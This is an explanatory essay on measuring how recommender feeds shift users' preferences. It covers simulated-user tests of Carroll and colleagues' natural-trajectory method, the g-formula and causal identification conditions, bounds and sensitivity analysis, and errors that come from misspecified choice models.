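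### A test with simulated users

Since nobody can observe real people's preferences, Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences they knew. The networks received only the slates and the users' choices, as they would on a platform.

In this simulation, preferences and types of content lie on the same circle, which is divided into 36 segments of 10 degrees. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite side of the circle. Users with preferences near 270 degrees choose very consistently. From a balanced slate, they are about 3,000 times as likely to pick a perfect match as its opposite. For users near 80 degrees, the ratio is only about 7. A recommender can get more engagement from users near 270 degrees, which is why the long-run policy drove users' preferences there.

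The simulated users tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, but they also give weight to their current tastes. The first tendency comes from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Curmei and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the paper for not discussing whether this theory is relevant to people who use recommenders. The criticism affects the test more than the method, since the networks aren't given the theory and would have to learn whatever rule real users follow.

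The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. As a benchmark, Carroll and colleagues used an *oracle*, which is given the true transition probabilities and does the exact calculation. No method can do better on average.

On validation data from the same policies, the network predicted the next preference about as well as the oracle, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. Its estimates of initial preferences were also close to the oracle's. For the natural trajectory of the whole population, the researchers simulated 1,000 users with random slates and no history, and compared the average beliefs with the preferences of 1,000 "real" simulated users on the same feed. The two distributions changed similarly over time, although the paper shows this only with a pair of plots.

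To test predictions of individual natural trajectories, the researchers took users from the validation data, estimated their initial preferences from their logged behaviour and predicted how those preferences would have developed with random slates. They could check the predictions by running the same simulated users again on the random feed. The network generally did somewhat worse than in the other tests. Carroll and colleagues think this is probably because the initial preferences are themselves estimates and because the random feed differs from the policies in the training data.

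That difference was quite small, however. For half of the data, the recommender picked its slates at random from a fixed set, each concentrated around one type of content. For the other half, it showed the neutral policy's slate 80 percent of the time, so 40 percent of all slates in the data were neutral ones. If the draws at each step were independent, about 400 of the 7,500 training trajectories contained only neutral slates, so the network was in effect trained on hundreds of examples of how users behave on the neutral feed.

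Carroll and colleagues did this to represent a platform that has used similar policies before. Real logs are rarely this well suited to estimating the natural trajectory. Even in KuaiRand, a log of video recommendations with random insertions, the platform replaced only one video in an otherwise normal list (*When Category Means Move*, 2026). The slates in the simulated data also never depended on the user's earlier choices, whereas a real recommender personalises them.

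The random policy also made the task easier because it always showed the same mix, so the researchers didn't need to simulate a user's choices to find out what she would see next. They could enter ten identical slates and train the network to output the natural preferences for every step directly. They say in a footnote that they did this instead of using the full retrospective algorithm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the full algorithm would work for a neutral policy that responds to users, such as a chronological feed that changes when they follow new accounts.

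### Measuring the size of the shift

With the natural trajectory as the baseline, the distance that Carroll and colleagues use to compare policies has the formula

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t(π) − x_t · u_t(π0)]

Here x_t is the item she chose at step t, and the dot stands for its value under the given preferences. D is large if she now enjoys things that would otherwise have bored her.

D is not strictly a distance, because it can be negative, and it reflects preference changes only when they affect the value of the items the user chose. Suppose a policy moves a user's preferences to 270 degrees when they would naturally have been at 80. If she picks an item at 270 degrees, that step adds almost 2 to the total. But if she picks one at 175 degrees, halfway between the two, it adds nothing, because the item is equally unattractive under either set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that other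 measures could easily replace D.

The researchers calculated both terms for several policies, once with the oracle and once with the learned networks. Some policies maximised long-run engagement, while others were also penalised for moving users away from the two baselines. They trained one policy of each kind directly on the simulated users and another on the learned model of those users. Subtracting one term from the other gives the following values of D.

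| Policy | Oracle | Estimated | Estimated as a share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 41% |
| Engagement only, trained on the model | 8.23 | 5.01 | 61% |
| With penalty, trained on the users | 0.71 | 1.54 | 217% |
| With penalty, trained on the model | 1.05 | 1.37 | 130% |

The estimates correctly show that the policies without a penalty change people more than those with one. Carroll and colleagues emphasise this comparison, and it would be enough to warn a platform about the worst policies. The estimated order within each pair is wrong, but the oracle's differences there are only about a third of a point, so this matters less than the errors in the estimated sizes.

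The learned networks' estimate is less than half the true shift for the policy with the largest shift, and more than twice the true shift for the policy with the smallest. The real gap between the two policies trained on the users is 7.87, but the estimated gap is 1.99. If a platform used these estimates to bar any recommender with a D above 4, the most manipulative policy in the table would pass.

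Most of the error comes from the natural trajectory. For the engagement policy trained on the users, the chosen items were worth 7.49 under the preferences users had developed, and the networks estimated 5.58. Under natural preferences, the same items would have been worth −1.09, meaning people would have slightly disliked them. The networks estimated 2.05, which is 3.14 too high. For the engagement policy trained on the model, the networks' estimate under developed preferences was nearly exact (6.49, compared with a true value of 6.40), but their estimate under natural preferences was 3.31 too high. In both cases, the networks placed natural preferences too close to the content the policy had pushed people towards.

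The model's accuracy also seems to depend on which users a policy learned from. A policy trained on the model can exploit only the user weaknesses that the model captures, so the model should predict the result well, but a policy trained on the users themselves can discover ways of changing them that the model has missed. This might explain why the networks underestimated the engagement of the policy trained on the users by almost two points and that of the other policy hardly at all. A deployed recommender trains on real people, so it resembles the policy that was harder to predict.

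### Newer models of users

Several recent projects also learn from data how users respond to recommendations, but most predict behaviour without separately estimating preferences. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a language model uses a written record of a user's past items and reactions to predict her reaction to a new item. The program then adds the item and the predicted reaction to the record and repeats the process. This is the same loop as in Carroll and colleagues' rollout procedure, except that the user's state is just her history.

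Such a model doesn't require a choice model, which removes one source of error. An analyst could run it with the deployed feed and a random feed, but the predicted clicks would differ partly because the two feeds show different items. To isolate changes in the user, the analyst could pause both simulations at the same step and have the model predict how the user would react to the same set of items. Differences between these predictions would reflect a change in the user, provided the model has learned how exposure changes people and doesn't just continue the pattern in the logs.

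*Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (2026) comes closer to the question of influence because it predicts how a slate will affect statistics such as the mix of categories in a user's future activity or how concentrated her interests become. A controller can then select the slate that moves these statistics towards a target. The paper uses the previous-policy baseline described in the previous section. It compares each slate with the one an existing recommender would have shown, so it measures the effect of deviating from that recommender, not the effect of the recommender itself.

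Other researchers simulate users with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a record of long-term interests and a short-term memory of recent interactions. It runs these users in a closed loop with different recommenders, which retrain on the simulated clicks, to see which ones narrow people's feeds over time. The long-term record keeps the simulated users close to their original behaviour, which resembles hedonic adaptation. How far their interests can drift is therefore partly set by this design rather than purely learned.

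*AlignUSER* (2026) trains a language model on recorded sessions to predict the next state from the current state and an action. For a shopping site, it might learn that clicking on a product opens the product's page and that an empty search returns no results. Learning how the site behaves makes a simulated shopper more realistic, but it doesn't teach the model how users respond to the site, which is needed to estimate a natural trajectory.

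*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates a neutral path using about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people over five years. The researchers vary the share of recommendations that users accept from 0 to 100 percent. At 0 percent, the "no recommender" baseline, purchases follow a model of the users' own choices. This gives a path of purchases rather than preferences. The path is also only as neutral as the data behind the choice model, which come from a site full of recommendations.

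The predictions of newer simulators can at least be compared with the behavior of real people. *UserArena* (2026) uses a test in which an online shop gave two groups of customers different ranking policies and measured how often they clicked. The paper runs the same two policies on 10,000 simulated customers with each of eight simulators and compares the predicted difference in click-through rate with the real one. The best simulator, OPTD, predicted 71 percent of the real difference, and AlignUSER predicted 2 percent. The general-purpose language models GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna overestimated the difference, predicting 158 and 215 percent of it.

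All eight predicted the correct direction, though for two of them the effect was so close to zero that getting the direction right means little. This resembles the result for D, where the learned networks correctly predicted which policies had the larger effect but not how large it was. The test covered only one pair of policies and only clicks, which are easier to predict than preferences because the simulators can train on them directly. Neither policy was neutral, so the test doesn't show whether a simulator could predict what the same customers would do on a random feed.

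## When can logs show what a neutral policy would have done?

A network trained on interaction logs will output a natural trajectory even if the logs contain no information about one. Observing preferences directly would solve only part of this problem. If every user answered a perfectly accurate survey at each step, the logs would contain u_t as well as the slates, and we would know exactly how each user's preferences developed on the deployed feed. We would still have to infer how they would have developed on a different feed.

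### Two explanations for the same path

In the numerical example, a user's interest in politics changes according to u_{t+1} = u_t + a(m − u_t) + b(s_t − u_t). Collecting the terms gives

u_{t+1} = (1 − a − b)·u_t + (a·m + b·s_t)

If every user always sees a feed that is 80 percent political, s_t is 0.8 at every step. The recorded path then depends on only two numbers, a + b and a·m + 0.8b, but there are three unknowns. Here are two sets of values that fit equally well:

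| | a | m | b | a + b | a·m + 0.8b | Long run, deployed feed | Long run, neutral feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed changes her | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The feed has no effect | 0.15 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both rows give the same path on the deployed feed, from 0.300 through 0.355 to 0.667, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Yet the induced shift is one third in one case and zero in the other. The logs don't *identify* b, meaning more than one value of b fits the data and the assumptions.

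Testing the model on held-out logs would not help, because both versions predict them perfectly. Good predictions are generally weak evidence about causes. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a model that uses past hospital stays to predict heart failure. Its predictions may be accurate, but they don't show that admitting fewer people to hospital would prevent heart failure.

A feed that varies can be just as uninformative. Suppose the recommender matches each slate to the user's current taste, so that s_t = u_t. The last term of the equation is then always zero, and b disappears:

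u_{t+1} = u_t + a(m − u_t)

With a = 0.05 and m = 0.4, her interest rises from 0.300 to 0.400 for any value of b. Under the neutral feed, it would end at 0.400 if b were 0, at 0.333 if b were 0.10, and close to 0.300 if b were very large. This is a practical problem because many recommenders are designed to match the feed to the user's taste. A feed that always contained ten percentage points more politics than the user's current interest would cause the same problem, since the logs would again provide only two numbers for three unknowns.

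The choice of baseline also matters. If a feed exactly mirrors the user's taste, she follows the same path as she would with no feed. An analyst who chose "no recommender" as the baseline could therefore calculate, without knowing b, that the induced shift is zero.

### What independent variation adds

Now suppose that a lottery occasionally replaces the deployed slate with the neutral one. Two users both have an interest of 0.30. One sees the 80 percent slate and moves to 0.355, and the other sees the 30 percent slate and moves to 0.305. The slates differ by 0.5 and the results by 0.05, so b is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. The speed at which paths settle shows that a + b is 0.15, so a is 0.05, and m follows from a·m + 0.8b = 0.10.

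Real paths are noisier. If other influences typically move a user's interest by 0.05 at each step, and the lottery picks the neutral slate 5 percent of the time, estimating b with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 observed steps. An even split between the two slates reduces this to 400, and a large platform can easily collect either number.

The variation in s has to be independent of everything else that affects the user's interest. If the feed becomes more political before an election, s varies a lot in the logs, but the election also raises interest directly. An analyst who ignored this would attribute the election's effect to the feed.

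### The conditions for a causal answer

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use patient records to estimate what a different course of treatment would have done. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a paper on software for such studies, states three conditions that together make an estimate possible. They also apply to recommenders if we treat each slate as a dose.

*Consistency* means that if a user's logged slates happen to be the ones the neutral policy would have shown her, her logged preferences are the ones she would have had under that policy. This can fail if the description of a slate is too coarse. For example, two slates can both be 30 percent political, one with campaign news and the other with satire, and affect her preferences differently. Consistency can also fail if her friends' feeds affect her preferences, because a neutral policy for everyone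 would change those feeds too.

*Exchangeability* means that among users with the same recorded history, the slate a user receives next is unrelated to how her preferences would have developed under the neutral policy. This requires that no unrecorded factor influences both the slates and later preferences. Lin and colleagues stress that data cannot confirm exchangeability.

A platform can in principle store every input its recommender uses to pick slates, whereas a doctor may act on an impression that appears in no chart. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) represents the recommender's case in a causal diagram. Recommendations influence which items users rate, and the system infers preferences from those ratings and uses the inferred preferences to choose the next recommendations. Users' true preferences affect every rating but influence recommendations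 only through recorded ratings. If the diagram is right, an analyst with the same records can adjust for this influence without observing the true preferences.

The records are often incomplete. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising systems in which several ranking models, auctions, filters and business rules together determine what a person sees. The logs come from a changing mixture of policies, and some steps after ranking leave no record.

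Users also partly determine what they see by searching, following accounts or continuing to scroll. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this problem for people who rate a chatbot's answers. Medical experts ask specialised questions, so they receive answers full of jargon, but they also like jargon more than other people do. Similarly, a user who has just joined a political party may search for political videos, but her interest would have grown even without them.

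The remaining condition is *overlap*, also called positivity. For every history that could arise under the neutral policy, the deployed policy must have had some chance of showing the slate that the neutral policy would show next. The constant 80 percent feed never shows a 30 percent slate, so it violates overlap at the first step. A feed that mirrors taste shows a 30 percent slate only to users whose interest is exactly 0.30.

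Adjusting for more of the recommender's inputs makes exchangeability more plausible, because an unrecorded cause is less likely to remain, but it can reduce overlap. If the analyst adjusts for all the inputs and the recommender has no random component, users who look identical in the data always receive identical slates, so the analyst cannot compare how such users respond to different slates.

### Robins's g-formula

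Earlier slates affect a user's preferences at step t, which then affect both the next slate and her later preferences. Lin and colleagues describe the same pattern in HIV patients. Earlier treatment affects a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, which then affects whether they start treatment and how long they live. Ordinary regression doesn't work well in either case. If we ignore preferences at step t, we confuse the slate's effect with that of the preferences that led to it. If we hold them fixed, we remove the effect that earlier slates had on them. In the recommender example, the deployed feed raises the user's interest by 0.268 over ten steps, but comparing users with equal interest after nine steps would find only the 0.050 added in the last step.

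James Robins, a physician turned statistician, published a solution in 1986, now known as the *g-formula*. Let h_t be the recorded history just before slate s_t, including the current preference u_t. If the three conditions hold, average preferences after T steps of the neutral policy are

E[u_T(π0)] = Σ u_T · P(u_0) · Π_{t=0}^{T−1} [ π0(s_t | h_t) · P(u_{t+1} | h_t, s_t) ]

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of preferences and slates. In words, we start with the preferences that users really had at the beginning. We let the neutral policy pick a slate, and then look up in the logs how preferences changed among people with the same history who saw that slate. We repeat this until step T and average the results. The deployed policy's own probabilities appear nowhere in the formula, because the neutral policy's probabilities replace them.

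A two-week example shows why this differs from looking at the users who always saw neutral slates. In the first week, 1,000 users receive a neutral slate by lottery. Afterwards, 300 are interested in politics and 700 are not. In the second week, the recommender personalises, so 10 percent of the interested users get a neutral slate again, compared with 90 percent of the others.

| After week 1 | Users | Neutral slate again in week 2 | Of these, interested at the end |
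|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 300 | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Not interested | 700 | 630 | 63 (10%) |

Of the 660 people who saw neutral slates in both weeks, 87 (13 percent) were interested at the end. But this group contains few interested users, because the recommender sent most interested users political slates. The g-formula applies the 80 percent rate to all 300 interested users and the 10 percent rate to all 700 others. The result is 310 out of 1,000, or 31 percent, which is what a neutral policy for everyone would have produced.

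With many steps, there are too many possible histories to sum over, so Lin and colleagues estimate the probabilities with regression models and simulate random paths. Carroll and colleagues' rollout procedure has the same structure, so it depends on the same conditions, but it uses a neural network instead of regressions and a belief about preferences instead of a measurement of them.

### Did the feed change users, or were they different already?

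People who watched a lot of politics last month tend to watch a lot this month. The economist James Heckman studied a similar pattern in employment, where people who are out of work one year are more likely to be out of work the next. Being unemployed may itself make it harder for them to find a job, which economists call *state dependence*. Or some people may always have had worse chances of finding one, which economists call *heterogeneity*.

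A classic urn example shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. Suppose each user has an urn with one red ball for politics and one blue ball for everything else. To choose a video, she draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If her first three choices are political, four of her five balls are red, so the chance that her next choice is political is 80 percent. All users start with the same urn, so any later differences between them come from their own choices.

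Suppose instead that each user has a fixed chance of choosing politics, and that these chances are evenly spread between 0 and 100 percent. Someone who has chosen politics three times in a row probably has a high chance, and the probability that she chooses it again is also 80 percent. The two models give the same probability to every possible sequence of choices. We could tell them apart with an intervention, such as making everyone watch politics for the first three steps. Urn users would then choose politics from a mixed slate 80 percent of the time, while users with fixed tastes would choose it 50 percent of the time.

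Personalisation makes this confusion worse because it links people's feeds to their lasting differences. Suppose the feed has no effect (b = 0) and a = 0.15. Two users both have an interest of 0.50, but one is heading towards m = 0.8 and the other towards m = 0.2. The recommender predicts this from their age, location and friends, and gives them feeds that are 80 and 20 percent political. After one step, their interests are 0.545 and 0.455. An analyst who doesn't know about m would divide the 0.09 difference in interest by the 0.6 difference in feeds and conclude that b is 0.15, mistaking the recommender's accurate predictions for influence.

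The analyst could estimate a separate m for each user from her earlier path. But this requires that her feed varied for reasons other than her changing tastes, and that m stays the same. An election or a new job can change m.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) report in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* that even a single snapshot of users' ratings, with no information about their order, can be enough to recover the ratings that reflect users' own preferences rather than the recommender's influence. This result depends heavily on the assumptions they state, because a snapshot contains less information than a sequence, and as the urns show, even an endless sequence of choices may not reveal whether earlier choices changed a person. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* likewise gives conditions under which a user's reactions reveal her initial preferences,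 but only within the paper's own model of how preferences change.

### Why long horizons are harder

A deployed policy that sometimes shows the neutral slate rarely shows it many times in a row. The table shows how often a user would see only neutral slates if each draw were independent.

| Chance of a neutral slate at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10^65 |
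| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10^15 |
| 80% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 70,000 |

If each slate has a 5 percent chance of being neutral, the probability of ten neutral slates in a row is about 10^−13. A platform would need more than a thousand ten-step histories from every person on Earth to expect a single example. Overlap holds formally because the probability is above zero, but no real dataset would contain the histories we need. The test by Carroll and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because so many of its logged slates were neutral.

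An analyst can learn much more from the logs by assuming that users have short memories. If a user's next preference depends only on her current preference and the current slate, the analyst doesn't need complete neutral histories. With 10,000 users, ten steps and a 5 percent chance that each slate is neutral, the logs contain about 5,000 neutral slates. The analyst can use these to estimate how preferences change in a single step, then chain the steps. The equation in the numerical example is based on this short-memory assumption.

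But the effect of a feed may depend on repetition. Suppose people put up with an occasional dull slate and begin to lose interest only after five in a row. The logs would contain almost no such runs, so the one-step model would fit the logs very well, but its prediction for the neutral feed would be wrong from the fifth step on. Checking the model against the same logs probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

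Describing slates by a few features can also increase overlap. A particular slate of ten videos may never have appeared before, but many slates with the same share of politics have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that this works if the features capture everything that affects people's reactions and if every combination of features can occur. If features always appear together, their effects can't be separated. For example, if the deployed recommender promotes only angry political videos, an analyst can't tell from the logs whether politics or anger holds people's attention. A random feed would also include calm political videos, and the analyst would have to guess how people respond to them.

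Another option is to estimate the effect of a smaller change in policy. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) reviews methods that don't require overlap and estimate what would happen if a treatment became somewhat more or less likely at each step. Doubling the odds of the neutral slate, for example, raises its probability from 5 to 9.5 percent. To represent this policy over ten steps, we would have to give a logged history of ten neutral slates about 630 times its raw weight. For a policy that always shows neutral slates, we would have to give it ten trillion times its raw weight. The estimate for the smaller change is far more stable, but in the numerical example, doubling the odds would lower the user's long-run interest by only about 0.015. This can help a platform decide on its next small change, but it doesn't show the natural trajectory.

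### The average user and the individual user

Suppose a platform runs a large, well-run randomised experiment. At the end, 50 percent of users on the deployed feed are interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of users on a random feed. The deployed feed therefore raises the share by 20 percentage points.

We still don't know how many people it changed. It may have made 20 percent of users interested and affected nobody else. Or it may have made 50 percent interested while putting off another 30 percent who would have been interested on the random feed. Both possibilities fit the experiment, as does anything in between, because each user received only one of the feeds.

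For a user who is interested in politics after a year on the deployed feed, the probability that she would not have been interested on the random feed lies between 40 and 100 percent. If we assume that the deployed feed never puts anyone off politics, the probability is exactly 40 percent, but the experiment can't confirm this assumption.

Robins's interest in causation began with a question of this kind. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that he testified in workers' compensation cases, where he had to say whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused a worker's illness or death. He and Sander Greenland later proved that epidemiological data can only give upper and lower limits on this probability, even when there are no unrecorded causes. The range of 40 to 100 percent in the example above would not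 settle such a case.

We can calculate the user's exact path under either feed in the numerical example only because the example leaves out chance and assumes that everyone reacts to the feed in the same way. Under these assumptions, if one user would be more interested in politics than another on the random feed, she would also be more interested on the deployed one. Statisticians call this *rank preservation*. *Causal Inference* describes it as implausible and advises against methods that depend on it. In reality, an average b of 0.10 could mean that half of users have a b of 0.20 and the other half are unaffected.

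If a lottery varied the same user's slates many times, we could estimate her personal b, assuming that her responsiveness stays the same over time and that the effects of earlier slates don't distort the comparison. Without such assumptions, the retrospective estimate of Carroll and colleagues is best understood as an average for people with similar records. That average is enough to compare recommenders, but not to show that a particular person would have turned out differently.

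### Using the randomness inside ranking systems

Many recommenders already contain some randomness, and platforms could learn from it if they recorded it. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose that each interaction's log also include an item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely the system was to show it compared with the item the user saw.

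For example, a system may narrow its choice for a user to a political clip and a cooking clip and then pick one at random. It may have chosen the pair for reasons nobody recorded, but those reasons are the same whichever clip it picks. Athey and colleagues call this a *micro experiment* with a single participant. By combining many of them, and giving each one more weight the less likely its random pick was, an analyst can estimate the average effect of showing the political clip. The method works even if unrecorded causes influence both the pairs and users' preferences. If the outcome were a later survey of interest in politics, the estimate would be evidence about something close to b.

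The result applies only to alternatives that the deployed system shortlists. If it never shortlists medieval music, the micro experiments can't be used to estimate how a user would react to seeing some in a random feed. The estimated effect of political clips also includes the effect of any anger or humour that tends to come with the political clips this system selects. Athey and colleagues estimate the effects of content features, not of whole policies, so extending their estimates from one clip to a year of neutral slates still requires a user dynamics model.

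Ordinary product tests offer another source of variation. Athey and colleagues note that large technology firms run thousands of randomised experiments a year, and describe earlier work that combines these experiments to study questions they were not designed to answer. If a test randomly gives some users a ranking with less politics, the assignment affects their interest in politics only by changing what they see. An analyst can then compare the two groups even if personalisation within each group depends on unrecorded facts.

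Malmir and colleagues at Meta address the case where the probabilities are missing. They train a model on logged ads to predict clicks and apply it to the ads that a new policy would have shown. A second model estimates how likely each of these ads is to have come from the old policy. Ads that the old policy would hardly ever have shown make up the new policy's *cold-start mass*. More logs can reduce the other sources of error but not the error from these ads, so they use the cold-start mass to decide when a platform should run a live test instead.

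The same check would be useful for a natural trajectory. If 60 percent of a random feed were videos that the deployed system never shows to a certain kind of user, the estimated click rate could be off by up to 60 percentage points, even with unlimited logs. But Malmir and colleagues consider only the immediate click. Over several steps, errors about those videos would also affect the predicted preferences that the next step starts from.

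### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Even when the logs can't determine the answer, they may rule out some answers. With the constant 80 percent feed, a + b must be 0.15 and a·m + 0.8b must be 0.10. Since m is a share, it can't be negative, so b is at most 0.125. If we also assume that b is not negative, the user's long-run interest under the neutral feed is between 0.250 and 0.667, and the induced shift is between 0 and 0.417.

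This range is wide, but it depends on fewer assumptions than a single number would, and it shows how much each assumption contributes. For example, if seeing politics can put people off it, b may be negative. Her interest under the neutral feed could then be anywhere from 0.250 to 1, and the induced shift anywhere from −0.333 to 0.417, so we would no longer know whether the deployed feed raises or lowers her interest.

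*Sensitivity analysis* applies the same idea to unrecorded causes. The analyst asks how strong these causes would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of assuming that there are none. Athey and colleagues describe work by Kallus and Zhou, who limit how far the true probability of each action can differ from the probability calculated from the records, then look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

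In the two-week example, the g-formula gave 31 percent. Suppose an unrecorded cause could at most double or halve a user's odds of getting the neutral slate in the second week, compared with other users with the same record. The true figure would then lie between 25 and 34 percent. If the cause could change the odds by up to a factor of five, the range would be 13 to 38 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 300 interested users, because only 30 of them saw the neutral slate again. Someone who knows how the ranking system works can judge whether a factor of five is realistic.

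### Which counterfactuals survive when rewards are unknown?

Some comparisons are still possible if preferences are hidden again. Economists have studied such comparisons using *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which people choose repeatedly and consider both the present and the future. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes a version of the logit choice model in which the value of an option includes the rewards it leads to later.

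Let r(x, z) be the reward a user gets from choice x in state z, and let γ be the factor by which she discounts the next step. For any function c of her state, the alternative reward

r′(x, z) = r(x, z) + c(z) − γ·E[c(z′) | x, z]

leads to exactly the same choices, where z′ is her next state. So even unlimited data on her choices can't reveal which reward is the true one. But if we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the term subtracted at each step cancels the one added at the next, and only c(z_0) remains. This depends only on where she started, so it disappears when we compare two ways of choosing from the same starting point. We can therefore find out how much better or worse off she would be if, for example, she chose political videos half as often on the same platform. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of her observed choice probabilities can stand in for the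 unknown reward in this calculation.

The expectation in the formula describes how the user's state develops on the deployed platform, but a neutral recommender would make it develop differently. The terms then no longer cancel, so two rewards that explain her past choices equally well can lead to different conclusions about whether the neutral feed would be better for her.

Economists usually solve this by fixing the reward of one option, such as setting the value of closing the app to zero in every state. This is a strong assumption in a study of changing preferences. If a user's evenings become lonelier and she watches more videos as a result, an analyst using this model will conclude that she has come to like videos more. The analyst would also have to know how her state would change under the neutral feed, which again requires overlap.

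## What happens when the model of the user is wrong?

Even with logs full of random slates, an analyst depends on a choice model and a user dynamics model. A mistake in either can distort the baseline while the model still fits the logs well. A tiny error can do the same if it recurs at every step of a rollout.

### Stronger tastes or more consistent choices?

When a user chooses between a political video and a cooking video, the logit model gives the probability that she picks politics as

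P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg))

where g is how much more she values the political video and β is her *decisiveness*, meaning how consistently she picks what she prefers. With a β of 0 she picks at random, and with a very large β she almost always picks her favourite. A gap of 2 with a decisiveness of 1 gives a probability of 0.88. So does a gap of 1 with a decisiveness of 2.

This becomes a problem when users change. Someone who joins with a gap of 1 and a decisiveness of 1 picks politics 73 percent of the time. If she picks it 88 percent of the time a year later, her taste for politics may have doubled. Or she may like politics as much as before but have become better at telling from a thumbnail which video she will enjoy. An analyst who assumes a constant decisiveness of 1 would conclude that her taste for politics had grown stronger.

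More choices between the same two videos would not settle the question, because the formula contains only the product of β and g. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the data can't separate the scale of rewards from the randomness of choices, so they follow the usual convention and fix the randomness at 1. This is harmless if everyone is equally decisive at all times. Otherwise, differences in decisiveness appear in the results as differences in preference.

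Carroll and colleagues (2022) call a known choice model "almost a necessity". If the analyst let both the choice rule and the preferences vary freely, either could explain any change in what a user picks. Even with a fixed rule, different beliefs about a user can imply the same choices, as described earlier.

In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for models that split preferences into a stable part and a part that depends on circumstances. For example, one model might score political videos as L + C, where L is a user's lasting taste and C is her extra interest during an election. Another might define "lasting taste" as L + C and use that alone as the score. Both predict the same choices for every user, so no amount of data can show which split is right, even though the second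 model's supposedly stable taste rises and falls with elections. Wang and colleagues can determine the split by restricting the form of the model, but their proof then assumes that the data are varied enough and that the chosen form is correct.

### Can prediction errors reveal a wrong choice model?

Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice rule by giving the network the wrong pattern of decisiveness around the preference circle and leaving the rest of the choice model correct. The network's estimates of preferences were still close to the oracle's, though they got worse when the pattern was more wrong.

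The validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts choices in held-out logs, rose with the size of the mistake. A platform can calculate this loss without knowing anyone's true preferences, so an analyst could try several choice models and keep the one with the lowest loss.

But the simulation made the mistake easier to detect than it would be on a real platform. Preferences on the circle differ in direction but not in strength, so the network can't make up for a decisiveness that is too low by inferring stronger tastes. Real people's preferences also differ in strength, and once the model allows for this, a gap of 2 with a decisiveness of 1 has exactly the same loss as a gap of 1 with a decisiveness of 2.

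Even if every gap is known to be 1 in one direction or the other, the loss may reveal only some mistakes about decisiveness. If a user's decisiveness is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the model can't predict more than 73 percent for a choice she makes 88 percent of the time, and the average loss rises from 0.37 to 0.43. If her decisiveness is 1 and the analyst assumes 2, the network can compensate by assigning an 80 percent probability to her preferring politics and 20 percent to the opposite, which gives the correct prediction of 73 percent for a balanced slate. Only uneven slates would expose this error. From a slate that is 80 percent political, she would pick politics 92 percent of the time, but the model would predict 85 percent.

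The loss also can't reveal when the model confuses two causes of clicks that always occur together in the logs. For example, a user might have no preference between a political video and another video but click whichever is on top 70 percent of the time. If the platform always puts the political video on top, a choice model that ignores position would infer a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of politics and correctly predict the 70 percent click rate in held-out logs. If a neutral feed put the videos in random order, she would pick politics half the time, but the model would still predict 70 percent.

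Finally, the loss only ranks models the analyst has thought of. Carroll and colleagues could compare theirs with an oracle, but a real platform has no oracle, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from people's unpredictability.

### States that the model leaves out

A model of the user with a correct choice rule can still be wrong if it leaves out something that affects how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about what a feed contains. Their method doesn't restrict what the hidden state can include, but they warn that learning such effects might take far more, and more varied, data.

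A simple example is a model that ignores satiation. Take a user with a decisiveness of 1 who normally prefers politics by a gap of 1 but tires of it when she sees too much. On the deployed feed, tiredness lowers the value of political videos by 1, so she picks evenly from a balanced slate. The model would infer that she has lost her preference for politics. After a week on a neutral feed, she might again choose politics 73 percent of the time, which the model would not predict.

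Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, criticise current user simulators based on language models for this kind of omission, arguing that they produce realistic short-term responses but miss fatigue, mood and changing preferences. Their own simulator gives each user three hidden states that change over time, and they calibrate these states against real interaction logs. But the model defines the states, so a good fit to the logs doesn't show that the "fatigue" state matches how tired people felt.

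Such states are hard to infer even from a written conversation, which usually contains more clues than a log of clicks. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had people shop for clothes with a chatbot and then rate how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn. Other people read the conversations and tried to judge the same feelings. Their ratings had a correlation with the shoppers' own of only about 0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A language model did about as well as the readers. Its ratings were much closer to the readers' ratings, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.49, so agreement between outside judges is weak evidence that they have understood the user.

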